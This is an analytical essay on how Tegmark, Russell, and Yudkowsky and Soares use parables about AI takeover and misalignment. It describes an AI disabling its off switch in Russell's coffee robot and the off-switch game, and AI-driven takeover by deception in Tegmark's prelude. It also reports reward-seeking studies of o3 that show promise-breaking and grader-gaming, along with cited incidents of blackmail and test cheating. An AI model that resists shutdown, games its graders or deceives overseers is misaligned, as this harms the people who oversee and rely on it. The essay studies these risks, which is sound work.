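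Other reviewers treated the prelude as science fiction. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for Physics Today, said the prelude reads like part of a screenplay and that such openings have become almost a trademark of Tegmark's. He called the book a cautionary tale, though a more optimistic one than Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking would tell, and wrote that AI might be "the weapon—or the enemy" that ruins civilisation. Much the same distinction separates the prelude, where people use an AI, from chapter 4, where an AI acts against them. Impett called the prelude "Asimov-esque". A contributor to a science fiction forum, in *Life 3.0 by Max Tegmark*, thought the whole book was speculative fiction with "a gloss of science-babble".

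Impett also complained that Tegmark has more to say about the structure of the Milky Way than about the part AI plays in global capitalism. That may be true of the later chapters, but it hardly fits the prelude, which is largely about how a business becomes a state. A critic of corporate power could use the story in teaching, because the Omegas win without ever using an army. They rely on ownership, advertising and services that are better than the government's, and they weaken the state partly by persuading voters to cut taxes.

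In a Guardian review that Mind Matters quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that fairly crude AI will transform society long before superintelligence arrives, because it will be good enough to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires. Elections and free markets would then lose their point. The Omegas' "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts a viewer's opinion a little and makes the next one hard to resist, illustrate Harari's fear well. If he is right, Tegmark could have told this part of the story without a superintelligence, and including one made a nearer danger look remote.

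### What Tegmark wanted from it

None of these readings exactly matches Tegmark's own aims. He hoped to stop readers from thinking about robots, with mixed success. The Publishers Weekly review opens with "The robot takeover", and Bloodworth writes of the "super-intelligent robots of the future". But Impett and Wyatt, who discuss the Omegas themselves, both describe a takeover through money, media and politics, as Tegmark intended.

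In Vice's *The divide between people who hate and love artificial intelligence*, Tegmark says he also set out to write an optimistic book, because people who think only about the dangers become paralysed by fear, while excitement about a wonderful future can get them to work together. This helps explain why the Omegas' world has so much in it to like, but it doesn't mean he recommends their plan. He ends by asking whether readers would want such a future, which would be pointless if the answer were obvious. Readers would immediately reject a cruel world government, but if a kind one came to power by deceiving everybody, they have to decide how much they mind the deception.

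In *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose (2017) objected that Tegmark made the exercise seem "divorced from reality" by neither defending nor rejecting most of the dozen futures he describes. Rose understood that Tegmark wanted readers to choose a future rather than be told which one was coming, and found this noble but a little naive. The criticism partly applies to the prelude. Readers can choose the future they want without knowing which ones are likely, but they need to know that to decide what to do. Someone who thinks the Omegas are the main danger might want strict laws on who may own powerful AI, while someone persuaded by chapter 4 might not want anyone to own it.

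### The Omegas in 2026

A student wrote in a *Reading response* to the story that ten years earlier it would have seemed just a tale, and that it was now a little scary to think how possible an AI like Prometheus had become. Some of its premises, which were fiction in 2017, are ordinary by late 2026. The leading private AI companies have stronger models than any they have released, and their AI helps to build its own successors by writing most of the companies' code and doing a growing share of their research.

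Real AI has still developed far more slowly than Prometheus, which overtakes its makers between breakfast and mid-afternoon on one company's computers. Real models have needed years of research and enormous data centres. Hanson objected that Prometheus learned its first paid jobs without vast hardware or large records of how people do them, and he looks right about this. He also doubted that one general method would produce skill at so many different tasks, but much the same kind of training has now produced models that write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. Neither result settles whether a fast takeoff is possible, because Tegmark's argument is about what happens when people no longer need to do any of the research, and they still do part of it.

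The Omegas' secrecy is the part of the story that has aged worst. They succeed because nobody else has anything like Prometheus. Some people speculate that they have a powerful AI, but a disinformation campaign is enough to protect the secret. *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, by the technical writer Tom Johnson (2026), describes a very different situation, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete openly with one another and China competes with the United States. More than a billion people use AI. A customer who wants a recording transcribed can now get an AI to do it, so the Omegas could hardly double their money by posing as human workers. And if an unknown studio released dozens of polished animated series in its first month, viewers would guess at once that it had used AI.

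Competition makes it harder for one team to win everything, but Tegmark did not think it would be enough. In another passage that Hanson quotes, Tegmark suggests that a world with several superintelligences controlled by rival humans might not last long, because whoever believed theirs was the strongest would be tempted to strike first. Hanson thought this was little more than intuition. Public use is not much of a safeguard either. The Omegas' vast and contented public enjoyed what Prometheus made but never had access to Prometheus itself. Today's users at least know which company they are dealing with, but they too get only the released product, while the company keeps its strongest models for internal use.

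Johnson compares the prelude with the later story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks both show a takeover by a quiet economic route that nobody would expect, and he concludes that people cannot foresee how a clever enough AI would defeat them. That lesson fits chapter 4 better than the prelude, where the Omegas intend to take over from the start and only outsiders are surprised.

Johnson is more sceptical about Tegmark's remedy. *Life 3.0* ends with the conference at Asilomar in California where researchers agreed on 23 principles for AI, which Johnson finds rather naive, like United Nations rulings that much of the world ignores. In his view, market competition and rivalry between countries determine where AI is going. The prelude is also hard to reconcile with Tegmark's closing claim that the tale of the future is "for us to write", because voters, workers and rival companies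 in the story do almost exactly what Prometheus predicts, and only the handful of people who own it have any control over what happens.

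## What do Russell's gorillas, King Midas and aliens establish?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses short comparisons rather than a long story, and each takes up a question the previous one leaves open. He uses aliens to consider whether people should be preparing for superintelligence, and gorillas to explain why it might threaten them. He then uses King Midas to explain how a machine could do harm with a goal that people gave it, and a robot sent out for coffee to show why they might not be able to switch it off. This leads to his proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want.

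Several reviewers liked this manner. Gilbey called the book vivid, though "far from a road map". The Slate Star Codex reviewer of *Human Compatible* admired how neatly Russell answers sophisticated arguments with a "well-placed metaphor", and credited him with making the risk sound normal after Bostrom had made it sound outrageous. The reviewer could imagine a parent reading the book and agreeing with most of it without ever becoming alarmed. Researchers have since tested an essay by Russell on readers, but how easily readers accept a comparison doesn't show what it supports.

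### An announcement from space

Russell gave his audience in Dulwich five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future before he told them about the aliens' message. The candidates were a catastrophe that kills everyone, a medical solution to ageing that lets everyone live forever, faster-than-light travel, a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and the invention of superintelligent AI. Russell picked AI because it could help people avoid catastrophes and achieve long lives and faster-than-light travel, if those were possible. He thought its arrival would resemble the aliens' in many ways but was much more likely.

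The analogy compares the arrival of superintelligence to an announced visit by aliens. It supports a modest conclusion, that people who would drop everything to prepare for the aliens should be doing more to prepare for the AI. It doesn't show what the AI would be like or whether it would be hostile. Barnett and others have criticised the comparison.

The joke depends on the aliens saying that they are coming and roughly when, and nobody can say either about superintelligence. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell responds to the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that such worries are like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argues that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid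 due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He suggests that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The arrival is certain in the asteroid story, as it is in the aliens story, so neither helps persuade a reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming. Russell offers that reader a story from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech at breakfast the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be proved wrong overnight about what is impossible, but not that experts usually are. A few pages earlier, Russell describes the opposite mistake, when the founders of AI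 hoped in 1956 to make a significant advance on machine language and reasoning in a single summer. Together, the two episodes suggest that experts are bad at predicting when advances will come and err in both directions, which is still a fair reason to prepare early.

Newspapers have found it hard to cover AI risk without portraying the machines as hostile. According to Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, Russell once guessed at a private meeting that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

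### The gorillas hold a meeting

In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell imagines gorillas meeting to discuss whether it was a good idea to let a more intelligent species come into being a few million years ago. They conclude, with sadness in their eyes, that it was not.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the same argument without the gorillas. Human intelligence gives people power over the world and other species, and people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things far more powerful than themselves. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He concludes that people have a problem to solve, but does not say that they are bound to fail at it.

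The argument assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power. The writer Kevin Kelly objects that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Russell agrees that no single scale fits machines, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program. He also doesn't expect AI to overtake people at a single moment. His argument requires only that machines become better than people at whatever it takes to get one's way.

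A larger difference is that gorillas did not design humans or have any say in what humans would want. Their history shows what can happen to a weaker species when a stronger one has its own aims, but not what happens when the weaker species chooses those aims, as people hope to do with AI.

Taken alone, the gorilla comparison would also be a good argument for not building superintelligence at all. The Next Web's review of the book mentions a ban as the apparent option, but Russell does not want to lose the benefits. In the 2022 essay he imagines AI raising everybody on Earth to a living standard respectable in a rich country, and he values the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion in today's money. If people are going to build superintelligent machines anyway, they need to know how one they designed could end up working against them.

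### What Midas should have asked for

In the talk, Russell goes on to Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine, and then to King Midas, whose wish comes true exactly as he stated it. His food, drink and relatives turn to gold, and he dies in misery. Russell uses the story to describe a machine with a fixed objective. He concludes that if the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable machine can destroy that thing while doing what they asked. In his lecture slides, Russell adds a corollary that isn't in the myth: "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" A wrong objective that is a nuisance in a feeble machine could be catastrophic in a very capable one.

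The Midas story explains how a machine could come to do harm, which the gorilla comparison does not. The machine needs no malice or aims of its own, because the people who built it gave it the harmful objective. Russell thinks this is almost inevitable once machines with fixed objectives leave the laboratory, since nobody can write down everything that matters. He points out that in stories where a genie grants three wishes, the third is always used to undo the first two.

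A more careful wish would not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell as saying that a good robot in the god's place would have asked Midas whether he meant to include his food and his family, and suggested that he point at the things he wanted turned to gold and say a magic word. Russell regards a request as evidence of what somebody wants, but not as "ground truth". On this reading, the god's mistake was as bad as Midas's, because the god treated one sentence as a full account of what Midas wanted.

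Russell's version of the myth is also harsher than Ovid's, in which Midas begs the god to take the gift back and the god lets him wash it off in a river. If people could always stop a machine, a bad wish would likewise do them only minor harm.

### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

Many AI researchers have told Russell that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He answers with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell's slides present this reasoning as a syllogism and then show the robot reaching for a Taser. In an interview excerpted in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, he contrasts the robot with a person asked to fetch coffee, who would not treat the request as a life's mission that justified killing the other customers in Starbucks.

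The coffee robot is more a very small model than an analogy. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and nothing else affects its score. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody will press its off switch on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch is therefore better as long as any penalty for doing so is less than 0.1, even if the robot has no fear of death or survival instinct. The same calculation works for almost any other goal, which makes it a simple case of the instrumental convergence that Bostrom describes.

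In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell looked for a way to change a robot's calculation about whether to let a person switch it off. Their robot tries to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly what that is. It can bypass her and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, giving her the chance to switch it off.

Suppose this robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the coffee would be worth 10 to her, and a 20 percent chance that she has a heart condition that would make it worth −20. She knows which is true.

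| What the robot does | She can drink coffee (80%) | She cannot (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches it and bypasses the switch | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Announces the plan and waits | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the robot aims to avoid hurting her, and she will stop it only if the coffee would hurt her. Her choice therefore gives the robot information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a robot never does better by bypassing a person who always chooses correctly, and does strictly worse if it thinks its plan might be either good or bad for that person. An earlier attempt by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had at best produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Treating the person's use of the switch as evidence gave the robot a reason to leave the switch working.

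This is the formal basis for the three principles in *Human Compatible*. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. Russell's slides then reverse the corollary to Midas, so that the better the AI, the better the outcome.

The essay *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* claims that Netflix follows Russell's three principles quite well, because its recommendations adapt when viewers' tastes change. But a system can adapt to people's tastes without aiming to satisfy them, and the social media algorithms that Russell criticises would easily pass the same test.

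### When the robot stops listening

The result depends on the person being a good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The coffee example shows how fast the robot's patience can run out. Suppose the woman makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether or not she can drink coffee. Waiting is then worth

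8 − 12*e*,

which beats the 4 that the robot expects from acting at once only if *e* is below one third. Now suppose the robot has watched her drink coffee for months and is 98 percent sure that it will do her no harm. Acting at once is worth 9.4, and waiting is better only if she errs less than about 4 percent of the time. The original model is kinder to her, since it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice still depended on how the robot's doubts compared with the person's mistakes.

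This matters for superintelligence because a very capable machine would learn a great deal about people and would notice how often they are wrong. To such a machine, most adults might look like the toddler. Ignoring them might do little harm if the machine's confidence were justified, but it could also be confident and mistaken. The Slate Star Codex review repeats Russell's example of a robot that learns from good evidence that somebody values a paperclip at 80 cents, when she actually values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence would correct it, but a robot that considered every possibility would learn almost nothing. Russell adds that people often act against their own preferences. A machine that watched somebody lose at chess and assumed every move was deliberate would conclude that the player wanted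 to lose.

Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their model the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. Russell's 2022 essay presents the result more optimistically, as evidence that an uncertain robot will generally defer to people. The result shows that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to defer, but that this reason can disappear as the machine learns.

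### Would an intelligent machine cook the cat?

A hostile review of *Human Compatible* in *Nature* objected to a starting premise of Russell's argument, his definition of intelligence, which depends only on how well the actions of a person or machine are likely to serve its goals. The reviewer listed some of Russell's examples and wrote, "One struggles to identify any intelligence here." In one, a domestic robot roasts the family cat for a hungry child. In another, an AI gives every human being tumours in order to find the best cure for cancer quickly. In a third, an AI removes the acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process.

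This complaint is reasonable in the ordinary sense of "intelligent", since nobody would call a cook intelligent who served the cat. But the tumour plan makes sense as research, because it would produce an enormous number of patients to experiment on. It is appalling because of the harm to those patients, and a machine whose objective included only the cure would have no reason to take that harm into account.

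Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in the chapter on which his article on the sceptics was based. Brooks thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve the goals people had set it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine may well understand those problems, but that they are "none of its concern". He borrows Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and illustrates it with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

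The reply works against anyone who thinks that competence brings good aims. It also relies on the machine having a fixed objective that leaves something out, which is how Russell thinks people build AI. A critic could accept his logic and still doubt that anyone would build a powerful machine that way, as some readers of Bostrom's paperclip example did.

The cat story is also a poor illustration of Russell's reply to Brooks. In Conn's telling, the robot cooks the cat because it "doesn't understand" that the animal's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value, a mistake that better knowledge would prevent. The machine in Russell's reply knows exactly what the cat means to the family and cooks it anyway. Readers who remember the cat could easily pick up the same misconception as readers of the paperclip story, that the danger comes from machines not intelligent enough to understand what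 people mean.

### Midas and the chatbots

The Midas myth is now a misleading picture of how machines misread instructions. Conn imagined a household robot that could cook dinner by the late 2020s. If you ask a language model today for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, it will give you a recipe for lentils or eggs. Models usually understand the unstated parts of a request very well, and a current chatbot in the god's place would probably have asked Midas whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too.

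In Russell's argument, the machine pursues something other than what people intended, but it need not misread anything. The way developers train models could produce this. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and the users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

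Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its graders or its users. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If both copies then write code in the style they believe the graders like, they are following the graders and not the users.

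The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The results changed much less over the run when the documents set users against the company's leaders, with no grader involved, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

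Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. One copy had learned from its documents that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. In a late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. In an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version could evidently keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

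Some of the models' written reasoning clearly shows the difference between understanding a request and pursuing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, describes a late version that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text nearby revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4. It is unlikely to have misunderstood the word "odd". However, the researchers chose the most striking transcripts, and the versions they tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also strong on short programming problems but weaker or unclear on some longer ones.

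The Midas story fits this case better if the wish stands for the grader's scoring rule rather than the user's request. Developers write a rule that captures most of what they want, and training rewards the model for satisfying it exactly as written. Midas got what he wished for, but developers cannot be sure that a model has adopted even the objective they trained it with. In Russell's comparisons, people insert an objective and the machine pursues it, which leaves out this difficulty.

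It also complicates his remedy. Russell wants machines to treat rewards as evidence of what people want. By his reasoning, a robot rewarded with a "thank you" should not force people to say it a million times, because the words matter only as a sign that it has helped. The later versions of o3 seem to have learned something closer to pursuing the thanks itself. Developers could train a model to ask permission and accept being switched off, but it might learn to do so only because graders reward it. Højmark and colleagues saw a hint of this when a model recognised one of their tests. Its stated reason for siding with the users was that the graders would reward this.

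## What do the parables of Yudkowsky and Soares argue?

Russell's comparisons apply to a machine that pursues the objective people give it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can count on a machine to do even that, and they spend much of the first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explaining why. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable, usually in a setting far removed from AI, that prepares the reader for the argument that follows.

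The stories of gods, aliens, birds and alchemists follow the order of the book's argument, which makes four claims. Greater intelligence brings dominance over other species. Training an AI to behave well does not make it want what its developers want. An AI that wants something else would have no reason to keep people alive. Developers do not understand their machines well enough to get this right at the first attempt, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is the only one they will have. The conclusion needs all four claims, so it matters how well each story supports its claim.

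### The ape god's boast

James Ball's Spectator review *The end is nigh* (2025) retells the parable of the gods. Each species has a god who made it, and the gods compete for dominion. Two million years ago, an obscure ape god announces that he has already won, although he needs a few more moves. The other gods are baffled and ask what the apes have, since the smallpox god can kill humans and scorpions can poison them.

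In the parable, gods are baffled by the success of apes that have begun to think. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that intelligence decided the contest, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) adds the next step in the argument, that a greater intelligence would take humanity's place. Russell drew much the same lesson from gorillas. The gods' bafflement also illustrates how an observer at the time could have missed the apes' advantage. Anyone comparing claws and venom would have ranked the apes near the bottom, just as someone watching for robots may overlook a program with no body.

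But readers know who won before the story starts, which makes the ape god look wiser than he may have been. If every god had made the same boast, one of them would still have been right. The parable also leaves open how large an advantage in intelligence has to be, and the "few more moves" took two million years. Ball found a similar gap in the book as a whole. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares explained how easily a far more advanced AI could kill everyone, but not how anyone would get to such an AI or why safeguards would inevitably fail.

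In another parable, the Aztecs wait confidently for the Spanish without knowing that guns exist. This supports the narrower point that the weaker side may be unable to name the weapon that defeats it. It is a good answer to anyone who won't worry about AI until they hear exactly how it would win. Still, the Aztecs' ignorance of guns did not make the Spanish dangerous, and people's inability to imagine a superintelligence's weapons is no evidence that it would have them.

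### Sweeteners, sperm banks and a red barn

Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", presents the book's main argument for expecting an AI to have the wrong goals. The chapter includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens who watch life on Earth from above. Like AI developers, they can see what a process rewards but have to guess what its products will want.

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring. Early humans did not need to want as many descendants as possible, because cruder drives had the same effect. Those who enjoyed sweet and fatty food ate better and had more children. But a taste for sweetness led people to nutritious food only while they had to get their sugar from things like fruit. As Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, people with better technology invented Oreos and Doritos. They also invented sucralose, which tastes sweet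 but supplies no energy. Contraception is a more direct example, since it lets people satisfy their sex drive without having children.

Similarly, developers cannot install a wish to be helpful. They can only reward helpful behaviour and see what results. On the book's companion site, in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth movements of its arm, approving looks from its owner, bright colours, or some mixture of these. Any of them would get the barn painted, and the differences would show only once the AI was clever or free enough to get what it liked in some other way. AI Frontiers suggests that an AI trained on people's approval might discover that it could get more approval by drugging them.

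To show how far people have drifted from pursuing reproduction, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, and that most showed little interest. They also ran an online poll that offered to have a million children born the next year each carry one of the buyer's chromosomes. At a price of one dollar, about 49 percent of more than 1,500 people refused, and at $10,000 only 30 percent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the figure should be about 43,500, which makes the refusals even stranger by evolutionary standards. They warn readers not to take the poll very seriously. Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not typical, and some may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" making the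 offer.

The human case is enough to show that a process can reward one thing and produce creatures that want another. But Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and the human case doesn't obviously support it. Most people still care about having children, as they admit in a note, and there are more than eight billion people. If an AI's concern for human welfare survived as well as the human interest in children has, the result could be bad without everyone dying.

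### The genome and the parameters

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company. They write that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. The founders therefore have a stake in the dispute, but their objection to the evolution argument is serious.

Barnett and colleagues accept that natural selection and AI training both work by repeated small adjustments toward some measure of success, but they think the similarity more or less ends there. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds much less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, so it shapes motives only coarsely. Developers train AI with gradient descent, which calculates how each of a model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, affects the score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it.

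They restate the difference by imagining that engineers train one program to train another. It would be no surprise if the second program had quirks that the engineers could not have predicted from the goal they set for the first. But we can infer little from that about a network that engineers train directly, with a goal and data they know. In their view, gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime, which changes the connections in the brain that produce behaviour. In that case, they write, "You do get what you train for." Someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral, for example, will very probably think so too.

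Versions of this objection are older than the book. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a program that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that edits it, and treats the brain as the inner algorithm and evolution as the outer one. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also compares evolution with learning in a single lifetime, but uses the comparison to dispute the inference that AI's abilities would suddenly leap ahead as humanity's did. Barnett and colleagues use it to dispute the claim about goals.

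Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to have answered the essay directly. They knew about the difference between natural selection and gradient descent, since their *Resources for Chapter 4* lists it among the questions the chapter covers. The barn painter example comes closest to a reply, because it does not depend on genomes. Suppose one painter likes red barns and another likes approving looks. If both paint every barn they see in training, both get full marks, and gradient descent has nothing to correct in either. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, which makes it a much finer tool than natural selection, but developers still use it to improve a score for behaviour, and here both motives get the same score.

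That seems right, but developers have another advantage: they can see the problem coming. They could leave the painter alone with a barn, mark it down if it stopped work when nobody was looking, and weed out a painter that only wanted approval. Early humans never faced selection in a world with sperm banks. How much this helps depends on whether developers can think of the situations in which good and bad motives lead to different behavior, and whether they can set them up safely. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a situation in which the AI could really seize power, and nobody can run that as a trial and correct the AI afterwards.

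One weakness of the moneylending example is that a child who absorbs the local view of interest already has a human brain, including whatever makes children care what other people think, while an AI starts without one. People can also learn a rule more narrowly than their teachers intended. In medieval Europe, where the Church condemned usury, merchants hid interest in the exchange rates of their contracts.

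### How alien are the drives?

An AI gets something human from its training, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses this to question the book's premise that AI motives will be alien. Models need to understand very early what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "harmlessness". Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, that a model playing a friendly assistant need not actually be kind, just as a model playing a grizzled sea captain does not become one.

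Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail by an early version of Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by Grok, which called itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are rare and distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. Further down the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares give better examples, of behaviour that doesn't sound much like a person's. One Claude model repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them, and GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models judged delightful.

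The dispute over alien preferences may not matter very much. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called it a red herring, arguing that people want different things too and that a single superintelligent human could be a disaster for everyone else.

Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 came eight months after the essay and are closer to the evidence requested in it. In them, training made the model side more with its graders. Yudkowsky and Soares were right that a model can learn something other than what its developers hope for. But this aim was neither bizarre nor very hard to foresee, whereas they had said that an AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict.

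### A prime number of stones

Chapter 5 is about what would happen to people if an AI did not share their goals. In its parable, bird-like aliens care that every nest should hold a prime number of stones, such as seven. Humans can recognise prime numbers, but they don't care whether a house has a prime number of bricks. Intelligence has not led humans to share the aliens' concern, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would not lead a superintelligence to share ours. The parable again illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this time from the perspective of the creatures whose values are at stake.

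Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil strange purposes, so it would not come about by accident, just as people would not happen to build every dwelling with a prime number of stones. Clara Collier quotes this conclusion in *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine.

A single house is more likely to satisfy the birds than this suggests. Among whole numbers close to a large number *n*, roughly one in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. A builder who had never heard of primes and used around 10,000 bricks would therefore satisfy the birds about one time in nine. But if the counts are independent, the chance that ten such houses all have a prime number of bricks is about one in four billion. The parable therefore supports near certainty only if a good future for people depends on many separate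 things going right by luck, since luck might be enough for one or two.

The parable of the birds also assumes that chance decides what an AI will want. A commenter on a review in the newsletter Changing Lanes found it contradictory that Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's preferences unpredictable and yet feel sure that they won't match ours. The two claims can be consistent, since someone who can't predict a lottery draw can still predict that a particular ticket will lose. But that prediction works only because every ticket has an equal chance, and developers are trying to make some preferences more likely than others. The parable therefore depends on the one about the two aliens in chapter 4, because an AI's goals would resemble a random draw only if training has very little influence on them.

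The chapter then answers five hopes: that people might be useful to the AI, trade with it, survive in some altered form that it found useful, make good pets, or not be worth killing. Collier thought some of the answers were good but complained that people had already given all of them in 2008. Transformer asked why, on this reasoning, humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied below the article that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species. The reply shows that a stronger species' indifference can be very dangerous, but it doesn't support the book title's claim that everyone dies, because most of those species still exist.

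None of these stories explains why an AI would want anything. The gods and the birds have wishes from the start. The reviewer for Changing Lanes considered this the fatal gap in the book, because chapter 3, which has to fill it, is only about 2,500 words long. Its main example is a robotaxi. One that had memorised the route from Toronto's city hall to the airport would be lost in Los Angeles, but one that could map any city and steer toward a destination would cope in both. Yudkowsky and Soares think this sort of general skill brings something like wanting with it. The reviewer objected that a taxi could find its way round a closed road without wanting anything, just as a chess program does when it defends its queen.

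I doubt this objection is fatal. A chess program's lack of any real desire to win doesn't make it easier to beat, and the danger the book describes comes from what an AI steers toward, whatever it feels. An experiment by Anthropic has since moved the reviewer a little toward the authors' view. Models grading transcripts gave favourable judgments about 74 percent of the time when told that an unfavourable one would get the transcript's author punished. When a favourable judgment would bring the punishment, the figure fell to 3 percent.

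### Alchemists and dragons

Later in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the people building AI to alchemists. They cite plans such as making AIs care about truth or getting AI to solve the alignment problem, and write that engineers who respect a problem do not sound like this. They say alchemists did sound like this when proclaiming "grand philosophical principles" for turning lead into gold. The comparison supports their claim that AI companies have techniques and confidence but no working theory of what they are making.

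Collier objected that real alchemists were nothing like this, since early modern alchemical texts are "painfully specific and process oriented" and Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy and about physics in much the same tone. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alchemists knew particular processes but not general principles, that in many cases this led to hubris, and that the two were not criticising tone. Collier answered in the comments that, to her limited knowledge, alchemists were no more hubristic than other scholars of their time, and that they sounded nothing like Elon Musk or Sam Altman.

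Collier's account is the more accurate history, though Yudkowsky and Soares invite her reading by focusing on how people "sound". Yet her correction could make the comparison more worrying. Many alchemists kept good notes and worked patiently, and they still could not make gold, because no chemical process turns one element into another. A careful AI researcher could be in the same position, so more care might not be enough. But alchemists could fail and try again for centuries, and some of what they learned went into chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument to show that AI researchers won't have that chance.

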